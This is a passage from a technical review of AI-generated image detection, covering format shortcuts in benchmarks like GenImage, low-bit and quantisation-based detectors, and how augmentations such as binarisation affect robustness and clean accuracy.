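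Li, Jiang and colleagues trained SAFE on ProGAN images of four categories. It scored 99.0% on the nine GANs that Zhou and colleagues also used, and 95.6% on GenImage, where seven of the eight generators are diffusion models. These scores are close to those of the fixed mapping, although GenImage was a harder test for SAFE, which had not been trained on images from any diffusion model. Scrambling the pixel values is therefore not necessary for a high score on these benchmarks.

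SAFE also casts doubt on the claim that high-pass filtering loses too much information. In Li, Jiang and colleagues' experiments, every method of isolating fine detail generalised better than training on the original images. The two groups used different filters and training sets, so whether filtering helps or hurts may depend on the design.

Each of the three augmentations improved SAFE's accuracy when added alone, and all three together gave the highest accuracy, whereas horizontal flipping had almost no effect. Moderate strengths were usually best, but rotation worked best at the full 180 degrees. Accuracy peaked when the colour factors varied by 40 to 60% and fell sharply beyond that. It also declined when the masks covered more than about 75% of the image. The augmentations barely improved accuracy on AIGIBench, perhaps because training there also included Stable Diffusion 1.4, which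 left less room for improvement.

Li, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that SAFE handles compression poorly. They applied JPEG compression at a quality between 70 and 100 to 20% of the training images, but accuracy still dropped markedly on compressed test images. They attribute this to the loss of the fine detail that SAFE depends on.

### The same detectors without the format difference

In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) tested existing detectors on GenImage after compressing the generated images at quality 96, the same as most of the photographs. The released version of SAFE scored 50.3%, no better than guessing, and NPR scored 51.5%. Li, Jiang and colleagues had measured 95.6% and 77.2% for the same two methods on the original files. Compression at quality 96 is nearly invisible and much milder than the quality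 of 50 used in AIGIBench.

Either a format shortcut or a real trace that even light compression destroys could explain this result. Results on another dataset, Synthbuster, help to separate the two explanations. Synthbuster contains 1,000 camera photographs and 9,000 images from nine generators, all saved in raw format according to Guillaro and colleagues. Compression therefore destroys no traces in this dataset, yet SAFE's average accuracy was 46.5%.

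The scores for single generators imply that SAFE labelled about four in five uncompressed photographs "generated". Each score is the average of the accuracy on the photographs and the accuracy on that generator's images. SAFE scored 59.5% with SDXL, a newer version of Stable Diffusion, and 9.9% with DALL·E 3. Its accuracy on the SDXL images is at most 100%, so its accuracy on the photographs must be at least 2 × 59.5 − 100 = 19%. Its accuracy on the DALL·E 3 images is at least 0%, so its accuracy on the photographs is at most 2 × 9.9 = 19.8%. On photographs from COCO, a standard collection of pictures from the web, SAFE made this mistake only 1.2% of the time.

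The same reasoning gives an accuracy of about 99% on the Stable Diffusion 1.4 images in Synthbuster. SAFE still classified these images as generated, but it did not distinguish them from uncompressed photographs. The photographs' lack of compression is the obvious explanation, though they also differ from web pictures in resolution and processing.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, varied the format of both real and generated images. They took 150 of each from each of 24 test sets and made four versions of every image: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP (another lossy format) and a simulation of three successive reposts on social media. They combined each version of the real images with each version of the generated ones, which gave 16 pairings, and computed the ROC AUC for each. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 50%. They defined the format gap as how much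 the AUC changes, on average, when the real and generated images swap versions.

Eight of the ten trained detectors had gaps between 5.7 and 35.7 points. NPR had the largest, and its AUC in its worst pairing was 13.2%. Destroyed traces would lower the AUC towards 50%, because the detector would have no information left to separate the two classes. A value far below 50% means that NPR usually rated the photographs as more likely to be generated than the generated images, so the format must have shifted its scores in the wrong direction. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison of content-hiding preprocessing, NPR was the strongest of the other methods, with 88.6% on the original GenImage. A high score on that benchmark therefore does not rule out heavy reliance on format. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested the pixel mapping.

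### Training on aligned images

If a dataset doesn't contain the shortcut, there is no need to hide it by preprocessing. Grommelt and colleagues matched the compression and size of real and generated images. Later work also makes each generated image from a photograph, so that the two show the same scene.

Guillaro and colleagues started with 51,517 photographs from COCO and generated 309,102 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They compared several ways of generating these images, each time training the same kind of network with blur and JPEG augmentation. The table gives averages over ten test sets, which include images from newer generators and from social media.

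| How the generated training images were made | Accuracy (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From a written description of the photograph | 61.9 | 93.5 |
| By encoding and decoding the photograph | 80.7 | 94.6 |
| By diffusion steps guided by the photograph | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| The same, with some parts repainted | 92.2 | 98.0 |
| The same, with the fullest set of repainted versions | 96.4 | 99.3 |

Accuracy rises by 34 points with the same blur and compression augmentation. The AUC rises by only 6 points, so much of the accuracy gain comes from a better cut-off between "real" and "generated". This is still useful in practice, because users have no labelled examples from an unknown generator for adjusting the cut-off.

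Chen, Xi and colleagues found that encoding and decoding a photograph leaves a subtler difference. The decoder restores fine detail that JPEG compression had removed, so the generated copy has more fine detail than the photograph. SAFE recognised 93% of such copies, but far fewer after they deleted only a small part of the finest detail. They therefore copy the photograph's finest detail into the generated image and blend the two images by a random amount. This reduces the fine differences between real and generated images, which the pixel mapping amplifies.

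A large pretrained network trained on these pairs scored 95.5% on GenImage with matched compression, compared with 86.2% when trained on decoded copies without the two extra steps. This is possible only if generated images differ from photographs in more than their finest detail, and if those other differences survive light compression.

Alignment reduces the dependence on format but does not eliminate it. In the 16 pairings of Xu, Zhou and colleagues, the detector of Chen, Xi and colleagues had a format gap of 6.9 points and a worst AUC of 75.7%. The detector of Guillaro and colleagues had a gap of 7.6 points and a worst AUC of 70.9%. Another trained detector, CuRe, had a gap of 0.6 points and a worst AUC of 91.1%, so training on generated images need not make a detector rely on format.

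## Quantised and binarised images in detectors of generated images

Quantisation removes the low bits of each pixel, which the pixel mapping of Zhou and colleagues keeps. Quantising to eight uniform levels leaves the top three bits, and thresholding at 128 leaves only the top one. A detector's performance on these images depends on how much of the generator's trace survives.

### What remains of a faint trace

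Suppose a trace raises every pixel by 2 grey levels, and all pixel values from 0 to 255 are equally common. Quantising to eight levels gives bins of 32 values, and only the top two values in each bin cross into the next. The brightest bin has no bin above it, so the output changes for 14 of the 256 values. With a binary threshold at 128, the output changes only for 126 and 127, or 2 of the 256 values. In a 224 by 224 image, about 2,700 pixels change with eight levels and about 390 with two.

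The differences that survive quantisation are rare but large. The ripple 100, 98, 100, 98 from the earlier example disappears because its values all lie in one bin, from 96 to 127. In a slightly darker area, eight-level quantisation turns the ripple 97, 95, 97, 95 into 112, 80, 112, 80, which is sixteen times as high.

Neighbouring pixels in a picture tend to have similar values, so the generator's trace pushes pixels across a threshold of 128 mostly along the lines where brightness passes through mid-grey. A bright sky or a dark coat keeps none of the trace. A pixel that has crossed appears as a small irregularity in a contour, which photographs also have, and the detector has no copy of the picture without the trace for comparison. Outlines and layout survive binarisation much better, but a good generator gets most of them right.

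### No direct test of binarised training images

None of the detector studies discussed here measures how binarisation or posterising alone, used as an augmentation, affects the detection of images from unseen generators. Amarantidou and colleagues came closest by training a detector with AutoAugment, but posterising is only one of many operations in that policy. *D3QE* (2025) uses quantisation error to detect images from autoregressive generators, but it measures the error in a space of discrete codes, not in pixel values.

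The effect of such training on the detection of images from unseen generators is therefore unknown, as is the loss of accuracy on clean images. Neither can be inferred from results in object recognition, where the useful cues are different, or from results with blur or compression, which remove different parts of a generator's trace. A direct test would involve training the same network on one generator at several bit depths, with matched file formats for real and generated images and unaltered test images.

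### Detectors that use only the lowest bits

Some detectors use the very bits that quantisation deletes. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LOTA*, process an image as follows:

1. Take the last three bits of each pixel in each colour channel. This is the remainder when the grey level is divided by 8, a number from 0 to 7.
2. Either scale the remainders to the range from 0 to 255, or threshold them, so that 0 stays black and every other remainder becomes white.
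3. Resize the result to 256 by 256 pixels and divide it into patches of 32 by 32.
4. Score each patch by adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, horizontally, vertically and along both diagonals. Keep the patch with the highest score.
5. Enlarge this patch and classify it with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

The thresholded version is also a binarised image, with one bit per channel. Each bit records whether the grey level is a multiple of 8, while ordinary binarisation records whether the pixel is bright. The table shows how many of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image change when a trace raises every pixel by 2 grey levels, again with all values equally common and before any resizing.

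| Operation | Possible outputs | Pixels that change |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 levels | 8 | about 2,700 |
| Threshold at 128 | 2 | about 390 |
| Last three bits, scaled | 8 | nearly all |
| Last three bits, thresholded | 2 | about 12,500 |

Thresholding the low bits and thresholding at mid-grey both give only two possible outputs, but thresholding the low bits preserves 32 times as many of the changes.

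Wang, Cheng and colleagues trained a detector on each of the eight GenImage generators and tested it on all eight. They report an average accuracy of 98.9% with thresholding and 98.7% with scaling, so reducing eight values to two did not lower accuracy. Accuracy was over 98.2% after training on a GAN and testing on diffusion models, and over 99.2% the other way round. The detectors classify each picture from a single patch, a sixty-fourth of the picture, so they cannot depend on its overall layout.

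When a third version also gave the network the original picture, average accuracy fell by 5.7 points to 93.2%. This suggests that visible content can mislead a detector even when it also has the fine differences, a question the pixel mapping left open. However, the third version also uses a more complex network to combine the two inputs.

Real and generated images in GenImage differ in file format and size, which may have raised the scores of all three versions, because compression and resizing both alter the low bits. The supplement to *LOTA* adds a harder test on single frames from real and generated videos. The detector reached only about 70% on it, perhaps partly because video compression alters the low bits of both classes.

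Cheng, Gui and Wang (2026), in *RAID*, keep all eight bits but reverse their order. If b₀ is the last bit of a pixel and b₇ the first, the new value is

r(v) = 128b₀ + 64b₁ + 32b₂ + … + 2b₆ + b₇

Reversing the bit order changes grey level 100 (01100100 in binary) to 38 (00100110) and 98 to 70, so the ripple's height grows from 2 to 32. Black and mid-grey, at 0 and 128, become 0 and 1, which shrinks the difference that a threshold keeps to a single grey level. Unlike quantisation, bit reversal is reversible.

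Cheng and colleagues also compared real and generated images one bit plane at a time. The distributions of the two groups were clearly separate in the three lowest planes but overlapped heavily in the high planes. A threshold at 128 keeps only the highest plane and eight uniform levels keep the highest three, so both operations delete the three lowest planes. A network might still distinguish the two groups from the high planes, since it could combine pixels in ways that the comparison does not capture.

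*Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) uses low bit planes as a fingerprint to identify which generator made an image, with only a few examples from each generator. The low bits therefore contain traces specific to individual generators, and probably traces that several generators share, and quantisation deletes both kinds.

The two bit-plane papers disagree about how the low bits of real and generated images differ. According to Wang, Cheng and colleagues, the low bits of photographs show object contours, while those of generated images look chaotic. According to Cheng and colleagues, the low bits of photographs contain natural noise, while those of generated images contain leaked image content. JPEG compression could produce the contours in photographs, because it removes faint detail in smooth areas but keeps more of it near edges.

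Cheng and colleagues also argue mathematically that reversing the bits weakens the visible content and leaves the trace. They split a picture into content, trace and noise, and reverse the bits of each part separately. This step is invalid because addition carries digits. For example, 127 + 1 = 128, which reverses to 1, but the reversals of 127 and 1 add up to 382. The evidence for the method is therefore its test results, which they say are better than those of earlier detectors on more than 40 benchmarks.

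High accuracy from low bits shows that those bits are sufficient on a given benchmark, but human judgements suggest that the rest of the picture is useful too. In *CoDA* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), people with professional experience in image analysis distinguished real photographs from photorealistic pictures by 13 generators with 75.4% accuracy. Deleting the last three bits hardly changes how a picture looks, so most of what these people used should survive quantisation to 32 levels. Binarisation also removes shading and most surface detail, and the study did not include binarised pictures.

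### Adding noise and quantising to measure colour

Detectors can also use quantisation to measure properties of an image. *Secret Lies in Color* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a detector of this kind, and CoDA is a later version of it. Both are based on the observation that generated images have more sharply peaked colour distributions than photographs.

CoDA compared 100,000 photographs with more than 60,000 images from each generator. The difference persisted in 2,000 pairs per generator in which the generated image followed the composition of a real one. In diffusion models, CoDA attributes the difference partly to guidance, a technique that makes an image match its description more closely but oversaturates the colours at high settings.

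The 2025 version of the measurement works like this:

1. Add random noise to the picture and quantise the result to 16 levels per channel.
2. Repeat this 500 times with new noise.
3. Average the quantised copies.
4. Subtract the original from the average to get a difference map.

Sixteen levels from 0 to 255 are 17 apart, so without noise a pixel at 107 always becomes 102. With noise, some copies give 119 or another level instead, and the average moves back towards 107. CoDA makes 50 copies instead of 500. In both versions, a small network with about 1.4 million weights receives the original picture and the difference map. The detector therefore still has the low bits, so its accuracy does not measure how well a network can classify quantised pictures.

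If s is the distance between levels and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the average of very many copies differs from the original value by at most about

(s/π) · exp(−2π²σ²/s²)

The difference is positive for values in one half of the gap between two levels and negative in the other half. If an image's values are spread evenly, the differences cancel across the image. If the values cluster in narrow peaks, the differences may not cancel, so Jia, Yuan and colleagues treat the map as a sign of uneven colour.

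This explanation depends on the noise being small compared with the gap between levels. CoDA's noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is 25.5 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The formula then gives these limits:

| Levels per channel | Distance between levels | Largest systematic difference, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 255 | about 70 |
| 4 | 85 | about 5 |
| 16 | 17 | practically 0 |

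With 16 levels, such strong noise averages out the rounding errors, leaving random variation from the limited number of copies and a distortion near black and white. The code in the supplement to *Secret Lies in Color* clips values to the range 0 to 1, so noise can only make a black pixel brighter, on average by about 10 grey levels. The map would then mark deep shadows and highlights more than peaks in the colour distribution.

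CoDA's description leaves unclear which pixel scale it uses for rounding. Its algorithm rounds values from 0 to 255 to whole grey levels, so noise of 0.10 would almost never change a pixel's rounded value. In its mathematical analysis, values run from 0 to 1, and rounding them to whole numbers amounts to binarisation at mid-grey. The difference map may still help a detector, but the reason is less certain than the analysis implies.

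Jia, Huang and colleagues report that 16 levels worked best, with 98.7% accuracy on GAN images, compared with 95.9% for 4 levels and 96.4% for 256. However, CoDA's results list the same 95.9% and 96.4% for weaker and stronger noise, not for other numbers of levels, and the figures for an early set of diffusion models match in the same way. Unless this is a coincidence, at least one set of labels is wrong, so these results are weak evidence about the best bit depth.

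### What the difference map adds

Jia, Yuan and colleagues tested the two inputs separately and together. For the first three rows of the table, they trained on ProGAN images. For the last row, they trained on photorealistic pictures from many generators and tested on FakeForm, their collection of 62 kinds of picture, such as posters, sketches and medical scans. The last row therefore tests generalisation to new kinds of picture more than to unseen generators. All figures are accuracies in percent.

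| Test images | Original only | Difference map only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly GANs | 95.5 | 78.6 | 98.7 |
| Early diffusion models | 94.9 | 84.6 | 97.5 |
| GenImage | 95.1 | 87.6 | 95.9 |
| FakeForm | 66.8 | 58.4 | 77.7 |

Adding the map to the original image improves the network's result by less than a point on GenImage, but by 11 points on FakeForm, where each input does much worse on its own. Another test used ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for training and photorealistic images from 13 other generators for testing. CoDA reached 91.0%, compared with 88.4% for SAFE and 91.8% for a much larger model that combines images and text.

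File format is unlikely to explain all of this. When Jia, Yuan and colleagues applied JPEG compression at quality 75 with a probability of 50%, accuracy on GenImage fell only from 95.3% to 93.7%. A detector that labelled every compressed image "real" would have misclassified about half of the generated images, or about a quarter of the test set.

The map helps most in colourful pictures. It raised accuracy by 15 points on images from games and 9 on photographs, but by only 1 point on black-and-white cartoons and 2 on sketches. On sketches, the map alone scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. The network with only the original picture scored 66.9% on black-and-white cartoons and 67.2% on coloured ones, so a lack of colour does not remove all the evidence. But those cartoons had not been binarised, and their low bits could still contain faint differences.

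Converting a picture to grey before binarising it removes all colour. Binarising each channel separately keeps some colour but reduces the distribution of values in each channel to one number, the share of bright pixels, so narrow peaks on either side of the threshold disappear. A general excess of saturated colour might still change that share, and using eight levels per channel would preserve more of the excess.

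Correlations between pairs of colour channels are another cue. In *CHROMA*, Sotelo, Gardella and Musé (2026) measured them within windows of 7 by 7 pixels, in camera photographs from RAISE and in images of matching subjects from five generators in Synthbuster. The correlations differed between real and generated images, most clearly in RGB and in Lab, a colour system that separates lightness from colour. The JPEG shortcut is an unlikely explanation, since Guillaro and colleagues describe Synthbuster's images as uncompressed. But the differences also varied between generators, so some may not carry over to unseen ones.

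The correlation between two channels is defined only if both vary within the window. After binarisation, many windows would be constant in at least one channel, so their correlation would be undefined. Quantisation to eight levels would leave more variation, but smooth areas would still have many windows with a constant channel. Conversion to grey leaves only one channel, so no correlation between channels can be computed.

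## Mixing transformed and unaltered images: what carries over and what it costs

Training on half-shuffled pictures helped networks recognise objects in Gaussian noise, so learning to cope with one distortion can help with another. How often this happens matters because nobody can train a network on every change an image may undergo. Transformed training images can also lower accuracy on unaltered images, by an amount that depends on the strength of the transformation and the share of the training set that is transformed.

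### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with networks on twelve ways of degrading a picture, including blur, low contrast, rotation and noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, so random guessing was right 6.25% of the time. Three networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people on greyscale and recoloured pictures, but worse on the other ten.

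The researchers then trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each of several distortions. Each network beat people by a large margin on its own distortion, but gained little on the others and sometimes lost accuracy. The clearest failure involved salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

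Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Two networks were trained on every distortion in the set except one kind of noise. They did well on the distortions they were trained on but scored only 11 to 14% on the omitted noise, where a specialised network exceeded 70%. Other networks, trained on half uniform noise and half another distortion, improved on a few distortions outside their training. But they also trained for twice as long, and longer training alone improved a network trained only on uniform noise.

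It is unclear why shuffling transferred to Gaussian noise when salt-and-pepper and Gaussian noise did not transfer to each other. One possible reason is that salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels unchanged and sets the rest to extreme values, so a network can learn to ignore those values. This does not help with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel slightly. Shuffled pixels have ordinary values and are harder to pick out, so the network may have to average over neighbouring pixels, which also reduces Gaussian noise. Another possible reason is that the shuffling experiment started from a network already trained on clean photographs.

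### Similarity between the training and test distortions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how closely an augmentation has to resemble a test distortion to help with it. They described each transformation t by its average effect on the features of a network trained with only basic augmentation:

f(t) = average over images x of [ g(t(x)) − g(x) ]

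where g(x) is the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The distance from an augmentation policy to a test distortion is then

min ‖ f(a) − f̄ ‖

where f̄ is the average of f over many random instances of the distortion, and the minimum runs over a large sample of transformations a drawn from the policy. A policy that only occasionally produces something similar to the distortion therefore still counts as close.

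In one study, researchers built 512 policies from all the subsets of nine operations, including posterise, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each. For 12 of 15 test distortions, the rank correlation between the policy's distance from the distortion and the network's error exceeded 0.6, so closer policies tended to give lower error. Some of the similarities are not obvious from the names of the operations. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture helps with motion blur because the result looks blurred. Solarisation helps with impulse noise because both insert bright pixels. Glass blur moves pixels at random, and networks trained with various augmentations responded to it as if it were noise. This supports the explanation that shuffled pictures help with noise because they are noisy.

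The measure failed for changes in brightness. Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness is a single property that varies a lot between images, so an average over images may describe it badly.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar distortions. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new kinds of distortion and kept the ten least similar to the standard 15, adjusting their strength so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on them as on the standard set. The table gives the error on ImageNet, in percent. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image, and DeepAugment distorts an image by altering its representation inside another network.

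| Augmentation | Standard distortions | New distortions | Gain on standard | Gain on new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Repainted pictures and photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every gain shrinks, but some shrink much more than others. Patch Gaussian, which trains the classifier on one kind of distortion, keeps about an eighth of its gain, while AugMix keeps more than half. The remaining gains also depend on which distortions the test includes. Without two of the ten new ones, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would do about as well as basic augmentation. Training on repainted pictures lowered the error on a regular wave pattern from 79.0% to 69.2% but raised it on sparkles from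 32.4% to 37.0%.

Edge maps helped far more on sketches than on paintings, which also fits the similarity explanation. By the same reasoning, binarised training images should help most with test images that look binarised, such as poor photocopies. This remains unsettled because the nine operations measured for similarity included mild quantisation but not binarisation.

### Shared features or separate rules

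A network that classifies blurred images well may have learned features that remain after blurring, or it may have learned separate rules for sharp and blurred images.

In *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks learn features that survive a transformation or special rules for the categories they have seen transformed. They transformed pictures from only some categories. During training, each picture from these categories had a 50% chance of appearing transformed, while pictures from the other categories always appeared unaltered. If training includes blurred cars but no blurred teapots, a network whose features survive blur should also recognise a blurred teapot, but a network with a special rule for blurred cars should not.

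They tested twelve transformations on photographs of faces and four on ImageNet. When few categories included transformed pictures in training, the networks recognised transformed pictures from those categories almost perfectly, but mostly assigned transformed pictures from the other categories to those few as well. The networks had learned to use the blur as a shortcut because it occurred only in certain categories during training, much like the file formats in GenImage.

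Transforming more categories during training raised accuracy on transformed images from the remaining categories, by an amount that depended on the transformation. For colour changes, transforming a few categories was enough, perhaps because ordinary photographs already vary in colour. Blur and filtering carried over fairly well. Rotation by 90 or 180 degrees hardly carried over, with accuracy rising only a few points even when as many categories as possible were rotated. The effect also grew much more slowly on ImageNet than on faces, which resemble one another more than ImageNet categories do.

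Jang and colleagues also looked inside the networks. If a unit's activity is a for the original picture and a′ for the transformed one, its invariance is

1 − |a′ − a| / (a′ + a)

A unit that responds equally to a picture and its transformed version scores 1, and a unit that responds to only one of them scores 0. A unit whose activity falls from 0.8 to 0.4 scores 1 − 0.4/1.2 = 0.67. A unit's invariance is its average score over the pictures that activate it. Average invariance rose with the number of categories transformed in training and tracked accuracy on the categories left untransformed. For rotation, some units responded mainly to upright pictures and others mainly to rotated ones, with many in between. Real networks therefore use both shared features and separate rules, and the balance depends on the transformation and on how widely training applies it.

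The twelve transformations did not include quantisation or shuffling. Quantisation leaves every pixel in place, as blur and filtering do, so it may carry over in a similar way. Shuffling blocks of pixels rearranges the parts of an object, which makes it more like rotation.

In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) further trained six convolutional networks on noisy pictures of either eight kinds of animal or eight kinds of man-made object. The networks became much better at recognising the trained group in noise and moderately better at recognising the other group. In VGG-19, the improvement common to both groups arose in the first layers and persisted through the middle ones, but in the last layers it faded only for the untrained group.

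This fits the poor results that shuffling gave when researchers trained only the last layer of a network. Jang and Tong also found that learning did not always carry over between groups. After networks had trained on moderate noise with both groups, further training on heavy noise with one group improved performance only on that group. People in the same experiment also improved only on the group they had practised.

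### Affinity and diversity

The measure of Mintun and colleagues compares augmented images with the test distortion. To predict clean accuracy, Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, instead compare them with the original images. They define two quantities:

- Affinity is the accuracy of a network trained on clean images when it classifies augmented validation images, minus its accuracy on the clean versions. It is usually negative, and a value near zero means that the augmented images are no harder for the network.
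- Diversity is the final training loss of a network trained with the augmentation. It is high when the augmented images are hard to fit.

The share of transformed images affects affinity in a simple way. If the network's accuracy is A on clean images and B on transformed ones, and the augmentation transforms a share p, then

affinity = (1 − p)A + pB − A = −p(A − B)

Suppose that a classifier's accuracy is 90% on unaltered images (A) and 30% on transformed images (B). Transforming a tenth of the images gives an affinity of −6 percentage points, and transforming nine tenths gives −54. A stronger transformation removes more from each image it is applied to, which lowers B and therefore affinity.

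Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained networks with 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet. Neither affinity (how closely the transformed images resemble the originals) nor diversity (how hard they are to fit) predicted clean accuracy on its own. Accuracy was higher with more affinity when diversity was equal, and generally higher with more diversity when affinity was equal. The two tend to conflict, as *DivAug* (2021) also reports, because a transformation that makes images harder to fit usually also makes them less like the originals.

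Because of this conflict, clean accuracy first rose and then fell as the share of CIFAR-10 images rotated by 60 degrees increased from 10% to 90%. Affinity fell in a straight line, as the formula implies. An augmentation can make images look quite unlike the test images and still improve accuracy on them. For example, rotating half the images by 45 degrees gave a low affinity, below −15 points, but raised clean accuracy by more than 2 points over training without augmentation.

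Diversity is a flawed measure for transformations that delete information. A blank image is impossible to classify, so replacing images with blanks raises the training loss and therefore the diversity. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out that a search for high training loss with no other constraints would end up erasing the images completely.

They also tested whether augmentation helps because it supplies new pictures. In one set of runs, they transformed each training picture once and reused the result in every epoch, so the number of different pictures stayed the same. Nearly all the augmentations then gave lower accuracy than no augmentation, and none gave a clear gain.

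Binarising every training image with a fixed threshold produces one new picture per photograph and removes the original. Binarising half the images at random gives the network two versions of each photograph, and varying the threshold gives it many. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also consider measuring diversity as the entropy of the augmented picture given the original. With a fixed threshold, this entropy is 0 bits if the program transforms every image and 1 bit if it transforms half of them. With 64 equally likely thresholds that all give different pictures, transforming half the images gives 4 bits. Variation helped in contrastive training, where random bins worked far better than fixed ones.

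Affinity and diversity describe clean accuracy, but we can learn little from them about distribution shift. In the earlier two-cue example, a network trained on clean images classifies by texture. It would score 50% both on pictures without texture and on pictures with swapped texture, so the two augmentations have the same affinity. But only training with swapped textures pushes the network to use shape on unaltered images. If texture is removed instead, the network can detect that it is missing and apply a separate rule to those pictures.

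### Classes that lose while the average rises

Mean accuracy can hide large losses in a few classes. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) found that the effects of regularization and data augmentation depend on the class, and Kirichenko and colleagues (2024) examine the harm to individual classes in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*.

Mean accuracy can easily hide large losses in a few categories. ImageNet has a thousand categories. If an augmentation lowers accuracy by 20 points in 20 of them and raises it by 1 point in the other 980, mean accuracy rises by 0.58 points. A researcher who chooses the strength of the augmentation by mean accuracy would accept this change.

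Classes that differ mainly in the cue the augmentation removes are most at risk. A zebra, for example, has an outline close to a horse's and differs mainly in its stripes. If training often replaces a zebra's surface with the texture of another object but keeps the label, the training set will contain many nearly identical shapes, some labelled "zebra" and some "horse". The network may then give less weight to stripes in ordinary photographs too, and confuse the two animals more often. Cars would be affected much less, since few other categories share their shape. Binarisation would probably do little harm to zebra classification, because the stripes have strong contrast, and more to classes that differ in colour or faint markings.

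Transforming training images of some classes may also reduce accuracy on other classes. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the classifier mislabeled transformed test images from classes that were never transformed in training, assigning them to classes that were. Reporting accuracy for each class reveals both problems without extra training.

### Ways to recover clean accuracy

The simplest remedy is to transform fewer images, which worked for both repainted pictures and shuffled patches. For detectors of generated images, it also reduced the losses on DeepFake and SAN.

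A small share of transformed images may be enough to make a classifier robust to that transformation. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of noisy training images, the error stayed low until that share was almost zero. They suggest that networks can memorise rare examples. They also found that adding many transformations unlike the test corruption hurts much less than adding a few similar ones helps, which favours broad mixtures.

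It may take a larger share of transformed images to change how the network treats unaltered ones. In the two-cue example, shape became the better rule only when more than a third of the images had swapped textures. A small share can therefore preserve clean accuracy partly because the network still uses the texture shortcut.

The second remedy is to finish training on clean images. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an augmentation, then switched it off partway through. Turning every picture upside down throughout training lowered accuracy on clean images by almost 50%, but doing so for only the first third of training gave higher final accuracy than training without augmentation. For many other harmful augmentations, switching them off only restored the accuracy of ordinary training. The researchers tried several switching points for each augmentation and reported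 the best, so the reported gains are somewhat larger than a user should expect.

These results are for clean accuracy only. In the experiment with repainted pictures, a final phase on photographs removed more than half of the gain in robustness. A short phase may preserve more of the gain, but neither experiment tested how the phase's length affects the loss.

The third remedy concerns normalisation. Many networks contain layers that subtract the batch mean from each feature and divide by the batch standard deviation. At test time, these layers use stored averages of both statistics. Transformed and unaltered images can have very different statistics. Suppose unaltered images have a mean grey level of 110 and a standard deviation of 50. If binarisation makes 40% of the pixels white and the rest black, the mean becomes 102 and the standard deviation 125. A batch with equal numbers of both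 has a standard deviation of about 95, so normalisation shrinks the variation in unaltered images to about half of what it would be in a batch of their own.

Keeping separate normalisation statistics for the two groups, and using only the clean set at test time, removes this interference. But it also makes separate rules for each group easier to learn, which could reduce the benefit under a shift. Mintun and colleagues updated only the normalisation statistics of a trained network on augmented images. The error still correlated strongly with the similarity between the augmentation and the test distortion, which suggests that the statistics matter for robustness. None of the experiments discussed here measures how much clean accuracy separate statistics would recover when training includes quantised or shuffled images.

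The fourth remedy is a consistency loss like the one in AugMix, which penalises different answers to the original and transformed versions of one picture. The two-cue example shows what the term does when the transformation removes texture. A network with separate rules errs on 5% of unaltered images and 20% of transformed ones, an average of 12.5%. A network that always uses shape errs on 20% of both. Shape and texture disagree in 19% + 4% = 23% of images, so the network with separate rules gives two different answers that often. If training minimises

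average error + λ · share of differing answers

then the shape rule wins when 20 < 12.5 + 23λ, or λ > 0.33. Above that weight, the network gives up the shortcut, and its clean accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. The consistency loss therefore makes augmentation act more like preprocessing, and it preserves clean accuracy only when the removed cue adds little to the ones that remain.

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) also reports a trade-off between accuracy on clean images and robustness to noise, blur and similar damage, and finds that how the transformed images are mixed matters.

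### Heavy augmentation in pathology

Hospitals stain, scan and store tissue samples differently, so a network trained in one hospital often fails in another. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, trained networks to tell cancerous from benign prostate tissue in slides from a Helsinki hospital, using an augmentation method they call StrongAugment. For each image it works like this:

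1. Pick a transformation at random from a list of about twenty, with a random strength, and apply it.
2. Remove that transformation from the list and pick another.
3. Continue with a fixed probability after each further step, up to five transformations in all.

The list of transformations includes blur, conversion to grey, changes to single colour channels, and posterising to as few as 1 bit per channel, which is binarisation. Pohjonen and colleagues made the ranges as wide as possible and trained no networks while choosing them, so the method is not tuned to one dataset. With two to five transformations per image, the program posterises between a tenth and a quarter of the images, and only about an eighth of those to 1 bit. Extreme quantisation is therefore a rare part of a broad mixture, and the results of Mintun and colleagues suggest that this is a sensible way to use it.

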